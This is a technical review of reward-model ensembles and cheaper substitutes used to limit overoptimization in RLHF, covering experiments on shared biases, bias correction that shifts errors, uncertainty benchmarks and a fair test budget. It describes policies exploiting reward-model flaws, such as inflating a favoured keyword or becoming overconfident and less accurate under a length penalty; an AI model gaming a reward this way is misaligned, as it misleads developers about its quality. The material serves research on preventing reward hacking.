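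The experiment used summaries from existing datasets, not responses from a policy trained against the ensemble, so it doesn't show that penalizing disagreement is useless in reinforcement learning. A penalty could work despite a weak correlation on ordinary text if the members disagree strongly on the few responses the policy would otherwise exploit. The variance penalty did help in the PPO experiments by Coste and colleagues.

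The same kind of test is practical for any substitute that returns several scores. A developer can collect a few hundred pairs of responses, one from the optimized policy and one from the starting policy, and have a trusted judge compare them. With 400 pairs, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.05, so a value of 0.25 would stand out. For a weight-averaged model, the test requires scores from the separate members.

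Disagreement also has to predict errors better than simpler signals do. A small difference between two responses' mean scores already suggests that the ranking may be wrong, and very long responses may be suspect as well. If disagreement doesn't improve on these signals, the extra forward passes add little beyond a more accurate mean. The same test applies to methods that push members apart, such as the nuclear-norm term for LoRA adapters, because they can increase disagreement without making it a better guide to errors.

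### A bias that weight averaging kept

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a case in which all members should learn the same error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a preference pair.

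When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But because the model's good answers contained the word, only the winner mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the loser did in 0.12%. A pair in which only the winner mentions "AI" doesn't show whether that answer won because of its quality or because of the word.

Hahm and colleagues trained four reward models on these pairs: an ordinary one, WARM, InfoRM and RRM. InfoRM is designed to discard information irrelevant to the preferences, and RRM adds training pairs in which the losing response answers a different prompt. The researchers then measured how often each model scored the version with "AI" higher in 1,000 pairs with otherwise similar content. They also used each model for PPO and recorded the share of the policy's answers that mentioned "AI", which was 19.4% before PPO.

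| Reward model | Prefers the version with "AI" | Answers with "AI" after PPO | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9% | about 100% | not listed |
| WARM | 96.8% | about 100% | above 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | at most 59% | at most 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | at most 67% | at most 70% |

The share of answers with "AI" rose much faster under WARM than under InfoRM or RRM, partly because WARM also improved the policy more. In this set-up the good answers contain the keyword, so any reward model that selects for quality also selects for "AI". Four outside reward models that gave lower scores to answers with the keyword in the matched pairs still increased its use in best-of-n. A fairer comparison of the three methods would measure how often "AI" appears in answers from policies with the same win rate.

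The matched pairs are better evidence about the reward models. WARM gave the version with "AI" an average bonus of 0.64 points, almost the same as the ordinary model's 0.61. But WARM's scores on the policy's answers had a standard deviation of 2.1, compared with 3.9 for the ordinary model, so the keyword counted for nearly twice as much relative to the spread of scores. The simplified model of weight averaging predicts this increase for a feature that every run learns, but different training settings could also have changed the scale of the scores.

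Hahm and colleagues don't say how many models they averaged, and they didn't test a full ensemble with either the mean or a conservative rule, so their study can't show that weight averaging handles this bias worse than score averaging does. A full ensemble trained on the same pairs would probably keep the bias too, because every member would learn it. Giving each member a different random half of the data wouldn't help much, because each half would contain about the same share of biased pairs. In a separate best-of-n test with ordinary reward models, it was enough for 5% of the pairs to carry the bias.

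Matched pairs can also reveal shared errors that don't show up as disagreement between members. A developer can choose a feature that might earn an undeserved bonus, such as lists, length or flattery, and write pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. If every member scores the same version higher and a trusted judge doesn't prefer it, the ensemble has a shared error. This method finds only biases that somebody thinks to test.

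### Biases that return in another form

Subtracting a known shared bias from the reward can replace it with another bias, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a single 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran four seeds for each setting.

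| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction worked. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the policy was optimized for another feature that the reward model overrates. Some of the effect may instead come from short answers having less room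 for hedging and reasoning steps.

They also prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. This is because the outcome depends on the starting policy, which the fixed set doesn't capture. None of the 30 published works on bias correction they surveyed reports enough evidence to tell the two apart.

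Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer should calculate the correlation between reward and length within prompts. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the answers to all AlpacaEval prompts, one published correction for length reduced the average size of this correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models gave higher rewards to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

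These experiments used single reward models, but an ensemble has the same problem. Subtracting the same length penalty from every member's score leaves their disagreement on each response unchanged, so that disagreement is no more likely to reveal another shared error if the policy finds one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run from at least two different starting policies. The developer should then measure the length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers, including the features the correction was not meant to change.

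## Choosing a substitute and testing it on an equal budget

Several papers report that a design that needs less compute or memory than a full ensemble matches or beats it. Most of their comparisons also varied something else, such as the order of the training data or the number of epochs, so a developer can't simply pick the design with the best reported result.

### What the published comparisons establish

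The table below covers five comparisons, four of them familiar. The fifth is from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which ran PPO with a full ensemble of five 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models. The paper's own design, PURM, is a single reward model with two heads, one for the reward's mean and one for its standard deviation.

| Claim | Members and rule | Data and training | Judge | Repeats |
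|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues: averaging weights beats averaging scores | 2 against 2, mean; also 6 against 2 | Same trained members in the 2-against-2 test | PaLM-L and a PaLM-XS reward model | One pair of members |
| Zhang and colleagues: LoRA ties with full in best-of-n | 3 against 3, mean | Same pairs, but only LoRA finished on the human labels | GPT-4 | 10 seeds |
| Ahmed and colleagues: heads match full in PPO | 3 against 3, minimum | One epoch for the heads, three for each full model | 6.7-billion-parameter gold model | 3 seeds |
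| Zhang, Ton and colleagues: a Bayesian last layer beats full in PPO | One 7-billion model against three of 3 billion, penalty on both | Similar total parameters | GPT-4, with people for unclear cases | 200 and 100 prompts |
| Sun, Cheng and colleagues: PURM beats full in PPO | 1 against 5; three rules for the ensemble | One training run against five | GPT-4o-mini | One figure per method |

The two-against-two test by Ramé and colleagues is the cleanest, but it covers only one pair of models. Zhang and colleagues give fair support for LoRA under mild best-of-n selection. The result from Zhang, Ton and colleagues is mainly evidence that one large model can replace three small ones.

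Three seeds are too few to show that a multi-head model matches a full ensemble. In the PPO experiments by Coste and colleagues, win rates had standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. If the runs by Ahmed and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the standard error of the difference between two designs would be 2.9 points. Two designs could then produce similar curves even if the true gap between them were as large as the whole benefit of an ensemble. Ahmed and colleagues also measured calibration, but only for the multi-head model, so those results don't compare designs.

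The results from Sun, Cheng and colleagues are less favourable to ensembles of any kind. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the win rates compare its answers with GPT-4o's. BRME is an earlier multi-head design.

| Reward used in PPO | Accuracy on RewardBench | Highest win rate | Training step of the highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 82.9% | 49.1% | 640 |
| Five full models, mean | 84.8% | 47.0% | 896 |
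| Five full models, minimum | 82.4% | 50.3% | 896 |
| Five full models, variance penalty | 84.0% | 47.8% | 896 |
| BRME | 81.4% | 40.7% | 832 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 54.7% | 960 |

The full ensembles delayed the decline but barely changed the peak. The mean rule had the highest accuracy of the three rules and the lowest win rate, so accuracy on a benchmark is a poor way to choose a rule. BRME did worse than one ordinary reward model, but the shared backbone may not be the cause, because BRME also adds a second training phase with a different loss.

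PURM's lead is also hard to interpret. Sun, Cheng and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 10 and 50 for PURM but took the ensemble's weight of 0.5 from earlier work with other reward models. PURM's penalty is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. A response with an extreme score overlaps little with the rest, so it can receive a smaller penalty. If all standard deviations are 1, two responses with equal means have an overlap of 1, and two whose means differ by 4 have an overlap of 0.14. With a weight of 10, a response whose mean is 4 points above all the others is penalised 8.6 points less than one whose mean matches the others.

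Later papers often leave out such conditions. *UMM-RM* (2025), on a reward model that merges several experts into one, cites Zhang and colleagues for the finding that LoRA ensembles are more effective than linear heads against reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues measured win rates, and their best-of-n experiments stopped at 200 samples. How an ensemble was trained also matters. *DMoERM* (2024), another paper on reward models with several experts, trains its five-member ensemble baselines with LoRA, so beating them isn't the same as beating ensembles of fully fine-tuned models.

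### Two benchmarks of uncertainty estimates

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four designs that return an uncertainty with each reward:

- 20 small nonlinear heads on a frozen backbone
- eight LoRA adapters of rank 16
- a Bayesian linear head on a frozen backbone
- a policy trained directly on preferences, whose implicit reward varies as 20 random dropout masks switch off different features

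The starting models were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models with extra reward training, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The LoRA and dropout designs were tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because they need more compute. Each design was trained on datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 pairs and then ranked the responses in each RewardBench pair.

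The benchmark's main score rewards confident correct rankings and penalizes confident wrong ones. A ranking is confident when the intervals around the two rewards don't overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the shares of pairs that a model ranks correctly and wrongly, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ the shares that it ranks correctly or wrongly with confidence. The score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

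Suppose one model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, 60% with confidence, and is confidently wrong on 5%. It scores 0.58. A second model ranks 85% correctly, 70% with confidence, and is confidently wrong on 10%. It is more accurate but scores only 0.48.

The Bayesian head scored best in most settings but fell behind the nonlinear heads after training on UltraFeedback. Model size and the starting model affected scores most, although the gains shrank at larger sizes, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Both frozen-backbone designs did much better when started from a Skywork model than from an ordinary Qwen3 model. With Qwen3, they scored below LoRA and dropout.

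The Skywork models had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 95 to 420 times as many as the benchmark's own datasets contain. The advantage of starting from them therefore comes partly from more data. The practical advice still holds, since a developer can download such a model.

The ranking of designs also depends on how wide the intervals are. *RewardUQ* multiplies the uncertainty by 2 for the nonlinear heads and dropout but by 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The benchmark doesn't include a full ensemble, a weight average or reinforcement learning, so it can help a developer choose an uncertainty estimate but can't show that a substitute limits overoptimization as well as an ensemble does.

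Pan, Yang and colleagues do include ensembles in their benchmark in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (June 2026). They trained models to predict numerical ratings, and each method then discarded the half of the test responses to which it assigned the highest uncertainty. The table gives each method's results on the remaining half, with $R^2$ first in each cell and mean squared error second. A packed ensemble fits several smaller networks into one by dividing its layers into separate groups.

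| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, random half | 0.357 / 0.611 | 0.563 / 1.481 | 0.850 / 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.369 / 0.437 | 0.607 / 0.949 | 0.863 / 0.073 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.395 / 0.433 | 0.632 / 0.473 | 0.881 / 0.110 |
| Packed ensemble | 0.462 / 0.476 | 0.710 / 0.491 | 0.905 / 0.103 |
| UARM, their own method | 0.543 / 0.387 | 0.794 / 0.383 | 0.985 / 0.013 |

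Neither the packed ensemble nor the deep ensemble is clearly better here. The packed ensemble has a higher $R^2$ on all three datasets, but a larger error on two. This can happen because each method keeps a different half of the responses. On HelpSteer, the figures imply a rating variance of 0.88 in the packed ensemble's half and 0.72 in the deep ensemble's. A method can lower its error by keeping responses with similar ratings, without getting any better at telling good answers from bad ones.

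The deep ensemble may also not be an ensemble of full reward models. All methods used a trained reward model as the backbone and a small nonlinear head, with up to 600 epochs of training and batches of up to 2,048 examples. These settings suggest that the backbone stayed frozen and the members were separate heads. The abstract mentions less reward hacking, but the experiments cover only rating prediction, and Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work.

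### Four questions before choosing

The choice of substitute depends first on which resource is the limit. If scoring compute is the limit, as in best-of-n with thousands of samples, a weight average or a multi-head model is the natural choice. If training compute is the limit, a weight average is unsuitable. If memory is the only limit, a LoRA ensemble is also an option.

The choice then depends on whether the developer will use the members' disagreement. Conservative rules require it, and so does choosing which responses to send to human labellers. If the developer plans to use the plain mean, a weight average is enough, and extra linear heads add nothing.

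Disagreement between reward models is worth computing only if it gives a useful warning, and even five full models don't guarantee that. Sun, Cheng and colleagues found that the scores of their five full models spread about equally on ordinary chat and on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, all of which were unlike the training data. However, they measured spread as the standard deviation of the rewards, and unless they had aligned the models' zero points, differences between those could have hidden a real signal.

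The choice also depends on whether the label errors are random or consistent. There is some direct evidence that weight averaging helps with random errors, though the benefit was modest with two members. If the labels have a consistent bias, no way of combining the members helps. In the keyword experiment by Hahm and colleagues, best-of-n with WARM and with two other robust reward models raised the keyword's frequency and the win rate almost identically as n grew. In that case, the money would be better spent on better labels or a judge with different biases.

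Finally, a developer should check whether a suitable trained reward model already exists. If so, a Bayesian head or several anchored heads on its frozen backbone are quick to build and test. If only a general language model is available, the backbone needs reward training first, or the members need adapters. If several reward models from different families are available, the simplest choice is to run two or three as an ensemble. Their weights can't be averaged, but they need no new training and probably share fewer errors.

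### One larger model, or a few averages

The same budget could instead go to a larger reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n win rates allow a comparison at roughly equal size, though they didn't set out to test this. Here, "shared" means the ensemble members come from the same pretraining run, and "different" means they come from different runs.

| Reward models | Total parameters | TL;DR | Dialogue |
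|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 220 million, shared | 1.1 billion | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Five of 220 million, different | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| One of 770 million | 0.8 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five of 770 million, shared | 3.9 billion | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Five of 770 million, different | 3.9 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The single larger model had fewer parameters than the ensemble with shared pretraining and beat it every time. Some of the gaps are tiny, and the judge was a larger T5 model, which may favour larger T5 reward models. In reinforcement learning on TL;DR with a weak KL penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model again beat the five 770-million-parameter models with shared pretraining, but it lost to the five with different pretraining.

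A LoRA ensemble therefore has to beat one larger model that takes the same compute to run, which is harder than beating a full ensemble of the same model size. A weight average takes no more compute to run than one of its members, so it only has to beat a single model of that size.

Another option is a small ensemble of weight averages. A developer could train six members, average them in two groups of three, and run both averages. This restores some disagreement for two passes per response, but it appears to be untested. If averaging weights acts like averaging scores, the two averages will be more alike than the original members. With a correlation of ρ between any two members' errors and g members in each group, the correlation between the groups' errors is

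$$\rho_{\text{group}} = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/g}$$

For ρ = 0.5 and g = 3, this is 0.75. Using a different pretrained model for each group should lower it, because the two averages could then make different errors. The members within each group would still share their pretraining, as weight averaging requires. Of the untested designs, this one seems the most worth trying.

### Conditions for a fair test

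A fair test sets one limit on training compute and another on compute per scored response, and lets each design use any model size and number of members that fit within both. Testing every design at the same model size is also useful because it measures what the members lose by sharing weights, but it doesn't show which design a developer should choose.

All designs should train on the same preference pairs. If one design trains in two stages, as Zhang and colleagues' LoRA ensemble did, the test should include a single reward model trained on the data in the same order.

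Each design should also use its best combining rule. To find it, the developer aligns the members' zero points, tries the same number of settings for every design, and chooses among those settings using prompts that aren't in the final test. The developer should tune the KL penalty the same way, since a good ensemble often allows a weaker penalty.

The judge should come from a different model family than both the source of the labels and the reward models. A gold model that supplied the labels can still be used as a second measure. If its scores rise while the judge's fall, the policy is probably exploiting a preference that the reward models learned from the gold model's labels.

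The runs can test protection against overoptimization only if they continue until the policy trained on a single reward model has clearly declined. For reinforcement learning, the developer should plot the judge's score against KL divergence. For best-of-n, plotting against n itself is safer, because the usual KL formula, which *DMoERM* also uses, gives only an upper bound on the divergence.

Each seed should rerun the whole process, including reward model training. The developer should repeat the test with clean labels, with a random 25% of labels swapped, and if possible with errors concentrated on close pairs. Every design must train on the same wrong labels.

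A useful summary is the share of the full ensemble's gain that a substitute keeps:

$$\frac{\text{substitute} - \text{single model}}{\text{full ensemble} - \text{single model}}$$

If the single model wins 50% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, the full ensemble 56% and the substitute 54%, the substitute keeps two thirds of the gain. This ratio is meaningless when the full ensemble doesn't beat a single model, as with the mean rule in the PPO runs by Sun, Cheng and colleagues, because a substitute that matches the ensemble then doesn't beat a single model either.

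### An example budget

Suppose a developer has 60,000 preference pairs and can choose between models with 2 and 8 billion parameters from one family. The unit in the table is a million forward passes of the smaller model. Training on one response takes about three passes, so one epoch over all 120,000 responses takes 0.36 units for a 2-billion-parameter model. An adapter run takes about three quarters as long as a full run. The LoRA ensemble uses half the pairs for its backbone and half for its adapters.

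The reinforcement learning run generates 128 responses at each of 3,000 steps, or 384,000 in total. The best-of-n test generates 4,096 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or about 4.1 million.

| Design | Training | Scoring, reinforcement learning | Scoring, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble, four 2-billion models | 1.44 | 1.54 | 16.4 |
| One 8-billion model | 1.44 | 1.54 | 16.4 |
| Four heads on an 8-billion backbone | 1.44 | 1.54 | 16.4 |
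| LoRA ensemble, four members on a 2-billion backbone | 0.72 | 1.54 | 16.4 |
| Two weight averages of two 2-billion models each | 1.44 | 0.77 | 8.2 |
| Weight average of four 2-billion models | 1.44 | 0.38 | 4.1 |
| Four heads on a 2-billion backbone | 0.36 | 0.38 | 4.1 |

The full ensemble sets both limits. In the best-of-n test, running it takes 11 times as much compute as training it, so a weight average cuts the total from 17.8 units to 5.5. In a single reinforcement learning run, the total falls only from 3.0 to 1.8. The LoRA ensemble uses half its training allowance, so the other half could go toward a second epoch or more settings.

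Starting with best-of-n takes less compute because the policy generates the responses once and every design scores the same ones. With a single 2-billion-parameter model as a baseline, ten seeds, and both clean and randomly swapped labels, the scoring takes about 1.7 billion forward passes. At 500 tokens per prompt and response, that is about 2,400 hours on a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Three seeds would take about 700 hours and could still eliminate the weakest designs.

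The developer can then run PPO with the single small model, the full ensemble, the 8-billion-parameter model and the best one or two substitutes. These runs need the most seeds. With a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between two designs has a standard error of 1.6 points even with ten seeds per design, which is just enough to detect a gap of about 3 points.

### Signs of failure

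Some problems show up during the test, before the final comparison:

- The reward and the members' disagreement both rise while the judge's score falls. A stricter combining rule may help.
- The reward rises and the judge's score falls, but disagreement stays flat. The developer probably needs new labels or an outside judge.
- One of four members supplies the minimum far more often than a quarter of the time. Its zero point or scale probably differs from the others'.
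- A weight average scores late responses well above the mean of its members' separate scores. Averaging has stopped approximating the ensemble on those responses.
- The heads of a multi-head model give almost identical scores everywhere. It is then effectively a single reward model.
- A design wins only with one KL penalty, one seed or one judge. The result may be due to tuning or chance.
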